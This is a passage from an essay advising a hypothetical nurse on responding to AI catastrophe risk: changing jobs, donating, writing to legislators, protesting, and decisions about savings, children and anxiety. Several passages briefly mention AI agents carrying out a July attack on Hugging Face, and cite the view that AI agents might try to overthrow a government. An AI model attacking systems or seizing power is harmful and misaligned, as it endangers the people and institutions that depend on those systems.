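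The objection is stronger for people whose work nobody else would do. If a novelist gives up writing to draft policy papers, nobody else will write her books, and counting expected lives doesn't capture what readers lose. The objection is also stronger for people who are exceptionally good at something else. A manager whose vaccination programme will save 2,000 children over the next five years, and would fail without her, should not leave it for a post where she would save 880 lives in expectation. The move would make sense only if she were fairly sure of the more alarming estimates of AI risk.

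Expecting to find AI risk work boring is a weaker reason to stay in a current job. Todd gives the example of Jess Whittlestone, who wanted to be a philosopher of mind but couldn't see how that would do much good. She went into evidence-based policy and then AI policy, and later led the AI policy team at a British think tank. Todd says she now finds the work very interesting. One example doesn't show how many people changed fields and stayed bored, but it suggests that people should try the work before deciding they would dislike it.

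Karnofsky thinks the best opportunities to help come from full-time work, because people are usually far better at their jobs than at anything else. For the same reason, he thinks people shouldn't rush into AI risk jobs that are only a mediocre fit, and would rather they stay out of the field, build their skills and wait for a great fit. Most of these jobs take judgment about difficult questions, so someone who just follows instructions may do little good, or may help with a plan that makes things worse. The nurse also loses less by waiting than she might think, because a mediocre applicant who gets a job that others want adds little to what the next person would have done.

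### When a change is likely to pay

Looking for a job can be worthwhile even when the chance of getting it is small. If the nurse spent 100 hours on extra shifts at $40 an hour instead of job hunting, she could donate $4,000 and save about 0.7 lives. In the contested post, she would save 80 more lives than the graduate but give up the 5.5 her donations would have saved, a net gain of 74.5. A 1% chance of getting the post would therefore justify a 100-hour search, leaving aside the value of her nursing. But if extra workers reduce the risk a hundred times less than in the middle case, she would save less than one more life than the graduate, and she would do more good by staying at the hospital and donating.

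Changing jobs is likely to be worthwhile for someone who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is at least a fraction of a per cent, believes that more people can reduce it, and has a skill that an employer has been unable to find. It helps if she can name the project she would work on and explain how it makes a catastrophe less likely. An experienced hospital manager has a strong case for moving if she has an offer from a biosecurity group that has spent six months trying to fill the post, particularly if she can return to her old job after a year.

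Changing jobs is unlikely to make sense for someone who would have to resign before getting an offer, or whose only way into the field is a junior research post that hundreds of equally good people want. It is also unlikely to make sense for someone whose current work does a great deal of good that nobody else would do, or whose new job would mainly help a company build more powerful AI. The nurse can find out which description fits her while she is still employed. If nobody has described a job that needs someone like her after ten weeks of reading and conversations, she should keep the one she has.

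## What a few hours can do without a change of job

If the nurse keeps her hospital job and spends two of her ten free hours a week on AI risk, she has about 100 hours a year for reading, talking to people, earning money to donate, writing to legislators or joining a campaign.

### Acting when it is unclear what helps

Karnofsky's *Call to Vigilance*, the last piece in his 2021 series, ends without the usual request that readers do something specific, because he thought it was still unclear which actions would help and which would do harm. He compared humanity to passengers on a plane racing down a runway who don't know why it is going so fast or what comes next.

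He recommended "robustly good actions", which are roughly those that look helpful however the open questions turn out. To prepare for later ones, readers could learn about AI and national security, meet other interested people, and move their careers closer to the subject when they had the chance. He also asked them to fill in a form about their skills so that he could find them when someone needed them.

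Karnofsky then thought it about 50% likely that transformative AI would arrive by 2060, so his readers could reasonably expect to have time to prepare. Many forecasts now put its arrival much sooner, and there are specific proposals to support. One is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that it would require companies that train the most capable AI to write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent reviews. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that the government could suspend a company's AI development if that development posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to maintain a way to shut down their systems.

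It can still be hard to tell whether a bill would help. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), one section of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on audits and incident reports. If Congress then weakened the federal rules, or the government didn't enforce them, Americans could end up with less protection than they have now. In November one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an explanation of the bill under which more protective state laws would remain in force.

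The nurse can ask her representative to support mandatory incident reports and to leave stronger state rules in place, even if she hasn't decided whether the whole bill is good. Karnofsky's caution still helps her choose what to ask for, but it gives her less reason to wait than it gave his readers in 2021.

### Ten hours of reading, and the news after that

Ten hours is enough to read Qureshi's argument for concern, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against alarm, a detailed account of the July attack and a summary of one bill. She would have an hour or two left to try a current AI system on something she knows well. She could then explain why informed people disagree and write a letter that asks for something specific, neither of which most people can do before they start.

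A single hour can change someone's views a good deal. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a short talk on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. People who had heard a little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk by 12 percentage points on average, and those who had heard a great deal raised it by 3. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and the rest did not change them.

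This fits with diminishing returns to attention, but it doesn't show that anyone learned something true. The audience had chosen to come, and their median estimate was already about 50%. There was no comparison group, and the speaker helped write the study. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour. So before the nurse settles on an estimate, she should read someone who disagrees with the first persuasive person she hears.

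Reading has similar effects. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans extracts from three articles about the dangers of AI. Afterwards the readers thought AI was worse for society and had less faith in safety testing. It was unclear whether the articles also made them more worried about people losing control of AI.

After the first ten hours, more reading helps only if it might change what she does. Half an hour of AI news a day comes to about 180 hours a year, nearly twice her budget, and most of it would not change what she does. For example, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and by mid-September it still had not had a hearing, though one sponsor hoped to get one in November. Someone who checked on the bill every day for those eight weeks could do no more about it than someone who checked once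 a month. The attack on Hugging Face was a good reason to revise an estimate of the risk, but someone who read about it three weeks late should have revised hers by just as much.

No trial of news reading supports this argument. An obvious exception is a vote called at a few days' notice, which a monthly reader might miss. She can join the mailing list of a group that tells members when to write. An hour a month should cover the rest.

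### Talking to other people

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 49 field experiments. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections. But most voters in those elections already know which party they prefer, and fewer people are likely to have a settled view on whether AI companies should report accidents.

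A later study of prejudice is more encouraging. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes three experiments in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. Prejudice fell, and stayed lower, when canvassers and voters exchanged personal stories without judging each other. In one of the experiments, conversations that used only arguments had no effect. *Shared demographic characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* analysed eight experiments with 6,139 people and found that speakers were not meaningfully more persuasive when they were the same age, gender or race as the listener.

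None of those experiments was about AI. The trials of AI messages are weaker evidence because they measure what people say in a survey or a focus group. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make them most likely to take an action such as signing a petition. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the strongest and the weakest. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about extinction came last.

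The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they didn't check whether anyone signed anything. Their focus groups also give a reason to doubt the top result, because people cared about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs might therefore do best in a survey but lead few people to write letters.

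The July attack on Hugging Face may have made catastrophe easier to discuss. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that tested messages about AI in July and August 2026. The first version of the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. The second replaced them with a plain account of the attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and they stopped treating talk of catastrophe as scaremongering. The groups were small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, so it's impossible to say how much of the difference was due to the attack.

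Participants in the first round supported specific rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, and in both rounds conservatives liked specific rules better than "more regulation". So the nurse could tell a colleague over lunch what happened in July, explain why it worries her as someone whose ward depends on computers, and name one rule she would like. She needn't be too anxious about saying the agents "wanted" to break in, because Hou and colleagues also compared articles that described AI in human terms with edited versions that didn't, and found little or no difference in how readers' views changed.

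Nobody has measured how many such conversations it takes to produce one letter or donation. But they require very little extra time from her, because she would have been eating lunch with her colleagues anyway.

### Giving money

Todd gives METR as an example of a good place to donate. He says it has around 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter. At that rate, finishing them all would take about four to eight years.

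If a full-time worker costs $200,000 a year, as guessed earlier, trained work on AI risk costs about $100 an hour. If the nurse works an extra shift at $40 an hour and donates the money, each hour buys 24 minutes of trained work. If she volunteers instead, and achieves a tenth as much per hour as a trained worker, each hour is worth six minutes of trained work. On those assumptions, she does four times as much good by donating as by volunteering.

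A hundred hours of extra shifts would bring in $4,000. In the middle case of the worked example, where the risk is 0.38% and doubling the field would remove a tenth of it, donating that money to work on AI risk would save about 3.5 lives in expectation, compared with 0.7 if she spent it on malaria nets. In the pessimistic case, where extra workers reduce the risk a hundred times less, the donation would save about 0.04, far fewer than the nets.

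The calculation assumes that more money leads to more work. METR is short of staff, and if it already has the funds to hire but can't find the right people, another $4,000 will change very little. Before giving to any group, she should find out what it would do with more money, and whether its unfilled posts are due to a lack of candidates or a lack of funds. She will also have much less evidence that a safety project works than GiveWell has for nets. But a monthly donation takes almost no attention once set up, and she can redirect it if she changes her mind.

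### Writing to legislators

The best evidence on contacting legislators comes from a campaign against school bullying. In 2011, Bergan and Cole randomly assigned Michigan's state legislators to receive no calls from constituents, or about 22, 33 or 65 (*Call Your Legislator*, 2015). They balanced the groups by party, chamber, past votes on bullying and other factors. Callers rang constituents, read them a short description of an anti-bullying bill, and connected anyone who agreed to help directly to their legislator's office. Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

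More calls made no difference. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suggests that a handful of calls may be enough because state legislators rarely hear from constituents on most subjects. He expects a smaller effect on well-publicised issues that divide the parties. AI is now well publicised, so 12 points is probably too high an estimate for a bill on AI safety.

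*Writing Your Representatives* describes another randomised trial, in New Hampshire, where an average of three emails per legislator raised support for a bill by 20 points. Each legislator there represents only about 3,000 people. Members of Congress each got 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, and may get 3,000 now. The post uses the two trials to estimate that changing the outcome of one vote takes 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress. The 90% range for Congress is 810,000 to 17 million, which may be too narrow because each trial covered only one bill in one state.

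The nurse should therefore usually start with her state legislators. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states could also move faster than Congress, where Democrats won both houses in November but will have to deal with a Republican president. She might still write to Congress about the FRONTIER Act, because it could overrule whatever her state does.

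Signing a prepared letter takes about two minutes, and writing one takes perhaps twenty. Senior congressional staff said in a survey that in-person visits were the most influential, followed by individual messages, with form letters well behind. That order is plausible, though staff have a reason to flatter constituents. The Center for AI Safety's web page *Reach Your Officials About AI* drafts a message, finds the right officials and lets the sender edit the text. The nurse could add a paragraph on what her ward would do if an attack took its computers down.

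Mass emails seem to achieve little per message. Supporters in Britain of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, have sent more than 10,000 emails. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that these persuaded five to ten parliamentarians to sign the group's statement, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Signing a statement also commits a politician to much less than voting for a law. In the United States, ControlAI says it has helped people send over 195,000 messages asking for a ban on superintelligence. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced plans for such a bill in September but hadn't yet introduced it, so legislators had nothing to vote on, whereas the Michigan callers asked for a vote on a bill that was already before the legislature.

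### Campaigns and protests

In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a large budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *Stop Congress from deregulating AI*, a campaign page, credits Americans who spoke up, while another, *Tell Congress to Oppose an AI Regulation Ban*, credits senators such as Marsha Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, who led the challenge. Both may be right, since public anger can make it easier for a senator to lead. But with a margin of 98 votes, no single letter decided the result, and the campaigners had a reason to exaggerate their part.

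The same pressure failed a few months later. In early December 2025, Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reported a poll by the campaign group Demand Progress in which most Democratic and independent voters wanted Democratic leaders to resist new attempts to block state AI laws. Later that month, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge such laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes objections from governors, civil society groups and legislators in both parties. An executive order doesn't need a vote in Congress, so persuading legislators couldn't stop it.

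The order achieved less than its opponents feared. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) reported in June that state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, and that the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money. But the White House helped defeat a bill in Utah that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. After the bill passed a House committee without dissent, the White House wrote to the Senate's majority leader calling it "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. Voters didn't punish him for the bill, though they may have been voting on other issues.

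The public's influence is easiest to trace when voters decide directly. In November 2026 they passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). These measures show that people will act on worries about AI, though restricting data centres does little to control AI agents.

The case for protests relies entirely on evidence from movements about other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research crediting the civil rights, climate and gun rights movements with putting their concerns on the political agenda. They also cite a count of nearly 300 American interest groups that have won a measurable policy change since 1945. That count leaves out the groups that won nothing, so it can't be used to estimate the odds of success. Successful movements also tend to be large and last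 for years, and nobody knows whether a small march about AI does any good.

A six-hour Saturday at a protest takes as long as writing 18 letters. The protest could still be worth attending if the organisers have a specific demand that she supports, or if she would meet people she could work with later. Karnofsky thought that getting to know others with the same interest was one of the main ways people came to do useful work. A local group that meets every month probably offers more chances to do that than a single march.

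### Whether one voice can matter

Theusch, the truck driver who told a reporter he had no way to control AI, is almost certainly right that no letter from him will decide a vote. The usual answer is to multiply the small chance that a letter will matter by the size of the stakes.

Suppose a message to Congress has a one-in-2.2-million chance of changing the outcome of a vote, and the bill would remove a hundredth of the risk from AI. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, AI is expected to kill about 30 million people, so the bill would save 300,000 expected lives and the message would save 0.14. Someone writing three messages an hour would save about 0.4 expected lives an hour, more than four times the rate of a full-time AI worker in the middle case.

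This is too good to be true. If it were right, safety researchers would do more good by writing letters than by doing research. After a bill wins a vote, the other chamber still has to agree, the president has to sign it, and somebody has to enforce it. The law might also remove much less than a hundredth of the risk. If only one changed vote in ten leads to a working law, and the law removes a thousandth of the risk, an hour of letters saves about 0.004 lives. She would save nearly twice as many by working for that hour and buying nets. Her letter could even do harm if the law replaced good state rules with poor federal ones.

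The other problem with the multiplication is that later letters add less than the first. In Michigan, 65 calls had no more effect than 22, and the nurse's fifth letter about the same bill will add almost nothing to her first. An estimate for one message therefore can't show what 100 hours of messages would achieve. The estimate is still a reason for her to write a few letters a year, about different bills, to officials who rarely hear from anyone on the subject. The chance that a letter matters is tiny and uncertain, but writing one takes her only twenty minutes.

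### A budget for two hours a week

The table divides the nurse's 100 hours for the first year. The split is a judgment, and the evidence isn't good enough to say that 10 hours of conversation is better than 15.

| Use | Hours | What she gets for them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the basics | 10 | Can judge claims and ask for something specific | One small survey, with no comparison group |
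| Keeping up | 12 | An hour a month to check for new bills and reasons to change her mind | Reasoning only |
| Conversations | 10 | Some colleagues who know what happened in July and what rule to ask for | Trials on other issues, small focus groups on AI |
| Legislators | 8 | Nine letters, and one meeting with preparation | Two state trials, neither on AI |
| Extra shifts, for donations | 60 | $2,400, or about 24 hours of trained work | Depends on whether the group can hire |

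She should do the reading first, which takes five weeks, because it affects how well she does everything else. She could then write to her state legislators about incident reports, and choose where to donate after asking a few groups what they would do with the money.

The 60 hours are the easiest part to change. If she thinks the pessimistic case is right, she can work the same shifts and spend the pay on bed nets. If she would rather not work more shifts, she could help her hospital test its AI tools, where her experience would be more useful than in a campaign. A person who can't spare two hours a week could do only the reading and the letters, which together take 13 hours in the first year.

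## How hard to push, and what to do about savings, children and health

The nurse's budget of two hours a week leaves eight free hours for her children, friends and sleep. If she thinks AI might kill her children, two hours can seem far too little. Some people who see AI risk as an emergency put off exercise, hobbies, saving or starting a family, and she might wonder whether to do the same.

### What kind of emergency it is

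Anna Salamon's *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022) proposes two tests. Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, wrote it because people had told her they were putting parts of their normal lives on hold over AI.

Her first test is how long the emergency will last. People can get more done today by skipping meals, sleep and exercise, but they will be able to do less later. Staying up all night may help with a task due in five hours, but it's a poor way to get more done over a year.

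The second test is how well the person knows what to do. A homeowner who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage knows what would solve her problem, so it may make sense for her to work long hours at a job that leaves her too tired to think. When nobody knows what would solve a problem, people do better to protect what makes them capable in general, such as their health, friendships and curiosity.

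Salamon thought that, on both tests, AI risk mostly called for something close to normal life. She wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period was a couple of years away or more than thirty, and she thought people knew little about how to make AI safe. She recommended doing the obvious work where people know what it is, but mostly building abilities that would help in many situations, such as scientific knowledge, honesty, and practice at finishing projects with other people. Her conclusion depends more on how little people know about what to do than on when the danger will come, so it still partly applies to someone who expects AGI within five years.

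People in at least some jobs know more about what to do than they did in 2022. An OpenAI engineer who noticed suspicious activity on 19 July had a short emergency and a clear task, so it made sense to work through the night. A nurse who read about the attack three weeks later could respond just as well the next morning as at midnight.

Salamon also thinks an emergency can improve a person's life by reminding her what matters, as a brush with death sometimes does. You can tell whether it has by what happens to her abilities. The alarm has probably done her good if she drops a committee she never cared about, takes up a course and sees more of her friends, but probably not if she relies on stimulants and says she has no time for exercise.

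### When trying harder makes things worse

Another reason to ease off, other things being equal, is that pushing hard makes it harder to judge whether the work is helping. People who work on AI risk have to keep checking this, because their work could do harm instead. The harder they push, the more they want to believe they are helping, and the less time they have for doubts. This applies much less to someone buying mosquito nets, because it is much clearer that nets help.

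Suppose a full-time worker puts in 40 hours a week, with a 75% chance of helping and a 25% chance of doing an equal amount of harm. On average she contributes as much as 20 hours of work that is certain to help (0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 40). If she works 60 hours and her poorer judgement raises the chance of harm to 35%, her contribution falls to 18 hours. The extra hours are worth working only if the chance of harm stays below a third.

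If the chance of harm had started at 5%, the extra hours would be worth working until that chance reached 20%. So the argument is strong for someone drafting an AI law whose effects are disputed, and weak for someone fixing a known security hole.

Trying hard plausibly distorts judgement, but the size of the effect matters. If working a 60-hour week raised the chance of doing harm only from 25% to 26%, the longer week would still be much better than a shorter one. The effect also depends on what a person is trying hard to do, because she can put a lot of effort into finding her own mistakes. People who take it easy fool themselves too. For example, a relaxed employee may never ask whether her project does any good.

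The argument is therefore a stronger reason to set aside time for doubt than to work a shorter week. The nurse is unlikely to exhaust herself at two hours a week. But she may become attached to a bill after writing several letters in support of it, so it would help her to ask someone who opposes the bill what she has missed.

### Whether short timelines justify a sprint

The best reason to reject Salamon's advice is that energy saved for 2035 won't help if the outcome is settled within two years.

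Suppose one person works 40 hours a week indefinitely, and another works 60 hours a week for two years but is then so worn out that she manages only 20. The second person works 20 more hours a week than the first during the decisive period if it falls within those two years, and 20 fewer if it comes later. Her approach is therefore better only if the chance that the decisive period comes within two years is above 50%. If she would recover enough to work 30 hours a week, the threshold falls to a third.

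Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. If that chance is spread evenly, the chance that it arrives in the first two is about 9%, far below either threshold. Someone who agrees with Christiano that AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as next year might put the chance above both. Salamon's second test would still apply, because she would also need work in which the extra hours helped.

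For someone who wants to push hard for a short time, giving more money is safer than sleeping less. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, Jeff Kaufman (2026) explains why he and his wife gave away $142,488 in 2025, 81% of their income, after giving half since 2014. He thinks this is a critical period for preventing a disaster. He also expects people who made money in the AI boom to start giving more, so donations now can help organisations prepare to use that money well. The couple took $72,000 from their ordinary savings but still spent over $42,000 on childcare for their three children.

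They could afford to be generous. Kaufman estimates that if they paid off their house they would still have about $1 million, and that those savings and their tenants' rent would bring in roughly $100,000 a year before tax. A nurse with two children and a few thousand dollars in savings would be taking a much bigger risk if she gave away 81% of her pay.

### Preparing for a normal future

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) is for people who fear that AI will kill everyone and don't know what to do about their own lives. Mowshowitz thinks that outcome is very likely if people build AGI soon, but he still argues that a normal life is worth living and preparing for.

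A normal future might happen, and a person who isn't ready for it will feel stressed long before it arrives. Her family and colleagues also need her to be ready. Mowshowitz thinks living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a day, a week or perhaps a month, but that after years of it a person would feel empty and dread the future. He does think people should bring forward a few things they have always wanted to do.

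He advises against taking on large debts other than a mortgage. A person who borrows money due in 2033 has to plan to repay it in case the world is still there, so the loan doesn't leave her with much more to spend. Soares and Yudkowsky add in *What does it do to your daily life to believe all of this?* that no bank would lend to someone who said she expected to die before the loan was due, and that they aren't willing to lie about it.

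Mowshowitz compares the situation to the Cold War and repeats a story that nuclear strategists at RAND paid nothing into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. Whether or not the story is true, anyone who made that choice in 1960 could have been old and short of money in the 1990s.

He doesn't seem to have changed his mind about saving. In November 2026 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime at about 70%, with much of the danger in the next two to 20 years. He was still planning for retirement, partly for his family's security and peace of mind, according to Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?*

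### What doubt about the future does to a pension

Suppose the nurse is forty and is saving money to spend when she is seventy. If there is a chance p that the money will be worthless by then, its expected value falls by the same fraction. She would lose as much if her investments lost an extra

1 − (1 − p)^(1/30)

of their value every year. A 20% chance that her savings will be worthless is therefore equivalent to losing about 0.7% a year, and a 50% chance to losing about 2.3%. Some people pay 0.7% a year in fund fees without noticing. If her savings would otherwise grow by 4% a year after inflation, a 20% chance of losing everything reduces the growth to about 3.2%, and a 50% chance to about 1.6%.

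A 50% chance that money will be worthless in ten years is equivalent to a much larger yearly loss, 6.7%. That is more than the 4% a year she expects to earn, so on average she would get back less than she put in.

How much she should save depends on more than the expected return, because an extra dollar is worth more to her when she is poor. Economists often assume that a 1% rise in spending is worth the same to a person at any income. Suppose she earns $60,000 a year and would save $6,000 if she weren't worried about AI. The last column of the table shows how much she should save under the economists' assumption.

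| Chance that savings are worthless when she needs them | Equivalent loss a year over 30 years | Equivalent loss a year over ten years | What she should save each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | $5,700 |
| 14% | 0.5% | 1.5% | $5,200 |
| 20% | 0.7% | 2.2% | $4,900 |
| 50% | 2.3% | 6.7% | $3,200 |

Someone who moved from 5% to 14% after the attack on Hugging Face would save about $500 less a year, or $10 less a week. Someone especially afraid of being poor in old age would cut their savings by less.

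A person who expects a 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years also has to consider the risk after that. If the danger passes, the bottom row still applies to the money she wants at seventy, and she should save about half as much as before. If the danger continues at the same rate for all thirty years, she has only a one-in-eight chance of needing the money and should save about $800 a year.

Employer contributions strengthen the case for saving. If the nurse's hospital adds 50 cents to every dollar she puts in, then even with a one-in-three chance of losing everything, she gets back on average what she put in, before any growth. Mowshowitz also points out that Americans can usually empty a retirement account early by paying a 10% penalty and the tax due, so they can still use the money if the world changes suddenly. The nurse's employer's scheme may not allow this while she still works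 there, so she should check.

All of this treats AI only as a reason the money might be useless. Kaufman describes three futures. In the first, things go very badly and savings don't help. In the second, the world becomes so rich that nobody needs savings. In the third, AI turns out not to matter much and savings are as useful as ever. He sees the third as increasingly unlikely, and now thinks he and his wife should stop paying into their retirement accounts.

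But AI could also take the nurse's job without killing her or making her rich, and then she would need her savings more than in a normal future. Kaufman allows for something like this, giving about a 35% chance that by 2028 the world will be strange, with people still alive but things not clearly good. He doubts that somewhat larger savings would make much difference in that world. That may be true for someone who already has $1 million, but a year's wages in the bank could keep the nurse from losing her house.

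Elon Musk has argued that people don't need to save for retirement because AI will create abundance. Olivia Mitchell, a pension researcher at Wharton, replied that greater wealth from AI doesn't guarantee that everyone will get a share, according to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*.

### What worried researchers do with their own money

In November 2026 Business Insider asked six AI safety experts about the danger and their savings. The table is based on the reports in Mint and Dagens PS.

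| Who | Estimate of the danger | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Saves as much as he can |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Still plans for retirement |
| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50% chance of extinction, perhaps within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
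| Nate Soares, MIRI | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Has not contributed for about ten years |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more because of AI |
| Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind | Extinction possible, but preventable | Has not changed his plans |

Their choices seem to depend more on how soon they expect the danger than on how likely they think it is. Krueger and Soares both give high odds of extinction within ten years. Yampolskiy's 99.9% estimate covers a century, so he could easily reach retirement before any extinction. He says that if there is a 0.1% chance of survival, he would rather not be poor in that future. But a 0.1% chance of needing the money would justify saving only about $7 a year on the nurse's salary, so his choice makes more sense if he thinks his chance of growing old is higher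 than that.

Soares' decision to stop saving for retirement has attracted the most attention. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* attributes it to his fear that humanity may not have a long-term future. But he and Yudkowsky write that their decision isn't very informative, because their investments and other outside income would keep them comfortable even if they retired tomorrow and lived to old age. A nurse without such income who stopped saving would be taking a risk that they don't face.

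Gleave fears that AI will take jobs, so he has put a large part of his savings into companies that supply AI's chips and computing power, while keeping about half in broad global index funds. If AI disappoints, he expects to have many years of earnings to make up the losses. Such investments could be a sensible hedge against losing a job to AI, since the shares might rise just as the job disappeared, but they don't protect anyone against extinction. In 2023 Mowshowitz objected on moral grounds to people worried about AI investing in AI companies that might be short of funds, because the money would help those companies build AI faster.

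According to the Greek newspaper Imera's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026), Kirsch understands why some researchers stop saving but wouldn't recommend stopping, because the future is so uncertain and people can still change it. The evidence from these six people is limited, since their work makes them unusual and some are well off. Seven personal finance and AI experts told Business Insider in January that people should keep saving even if AI transforms the economy.

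### Whether to stay at university

Some people started rearranging their lives soon after ChatGPT appeared. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes Joshua Clymer, a second-year Columbia student who had taken a gap year to work at the Center for AI Safety and didn't expect to return to college. He thought AI would very probably replace most jobs within two decades, and saw no reason to spend two more years on a degree when he could help prevent a catastrophe now.

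Clymer already had useful work to go to, so a student who leaves without any is making a very different choice. Ord's odds imply only about a 9% chance that transformative AI will arrive during the two years it takes to finish the degree. A student with an offer can ask for a leave of absence instead of withdrawing, then try the work for a year and go back if the job ends or the forecast changes.

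Marketplace also interviewed Sharon Korinek and her husband Anton, an economist who studies AI. They had stopped saving for college because they didn't expect their children to go, and were using some of the money for an expensive holiday. If they were wrong, much of the harm would fall on their children. The nurse could save money for her children without reserving it for university, so that they could use it for a course, a house or living expenses in a bad year.

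Parents who don't expect a catastrophe are also having doubts about college. In a survey reported by Education Next, two thirds of parents said AI was affecting their view of the value of college, 37% were looking harder at whether graduates found jobs, and 36% at whether the college taught AI skills. Both are worth checking before choosing a course, but they concern careers, and a student can act on them without any view about extinction.

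### Whether to have children

Steven Adler, who led safety work at OpenAI, said after leaving that he couldn't help wondering whether humanity would last long enough for him to raise a family (Fortune, 2025). Krueger has decided not to have children.

Mowshowitz thinks people should still have children. He would rather exist for a short time than never exist, and he thinks children make their parents' lives better and give them something to protect. He makes an exception for a handful of people who are unusually well placed to help with AI risk, and tells his readers they aren't among them. Salamon objects when people give up on love or children because they think AI risk demands it. She fears that suppressing their deepest goals damages their capacity to care about anything, though she calls this probably the hardest of her opinions to justify.

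These arguments assume that a short life can still be good. Someone might agree that a happy childhood is worth having even if the child dies young, and still fear that AI would bring great suffering before or instead of an early death. Whether to have a child then depends partly on how likely she thinks such suffering is, and she has little evidence to go on. It also depends on how much she wants a child, which she can't learn from a forecast.

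Waiting for better information has drawbacks too. A person who stops saving for five years can start again and make up some of the loss, but a woman of 38 who waits five years to see whether AI is dangerous may no longer be able to have a child. If she wants one and thinks there is a 14% chance of catastrophe, there is still an 86% chance that no catastrophe happens and she lives with the consequences of having waited.

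The nurse already has two children, so she has to decide what to tell them. Mowshowitz wouldn't hide the danger from his own children, but he sees no use in telling a child that she may not grow up. The nurse could answer her children's questions honestly without bringing up probability estimates.

### Anxiety and burnout

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic. Polls of worry about AI can't measure how many people are so anxious that it harms their health, because people can be worried and still sleep well.

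Boaz Barak, a professor who works on AI alignment at OpenAI, wrote *You will be OK* to reassure young people. He argues that people who can't affect the chance of doom should concentrate on the futures they can affect. He says they should take sensible precautions, as they do when they wear a seat belt, and then stop thinking about the risk. He expects people to be needed for at least several decades and calls the change "a marathon, not a sprint". In January 2026 he added that he couldn't promise that every reader would be fine, but meant that this was the most likely outcome and a good assumption to live by.

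Several readers thought he had missed the point. One replied that young people were reacting to the uncertainty itself. They could prepare for a bad economy, but not for one in which AI might take nearly all the jobs or hardly any, especially when they had no money to hedge with and experts disagreed. Another suspected that AI companies attract people who are unusually optimistic.

Those are good reasons to doubt Barak's prediction, but not his advice about where to direct attention, because worrying more won't settle the experts' disagreement. A student who doesn't know what to study needs more than reassurance, though, and would get more from talking to people who do the jobs she is considering.

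People may hope that doing something about AI risk will make them less afraid of it. This could work for someone who feels helpless, because they could then point to something they had done, such as writing to legislators. But Salamon sees more burnout among people working on AI safety than she thinks is useful, and some have told her that they lost serious hobbies or intellectual interests because of the work. So the work doesn't protect everyone from distress. It may not have caused the distress either, because very anxious people may be more likely to choose such work. To find out how taking action affects people, researchers would have to assign worried people at random to take action or not, and compare how they felt months later.

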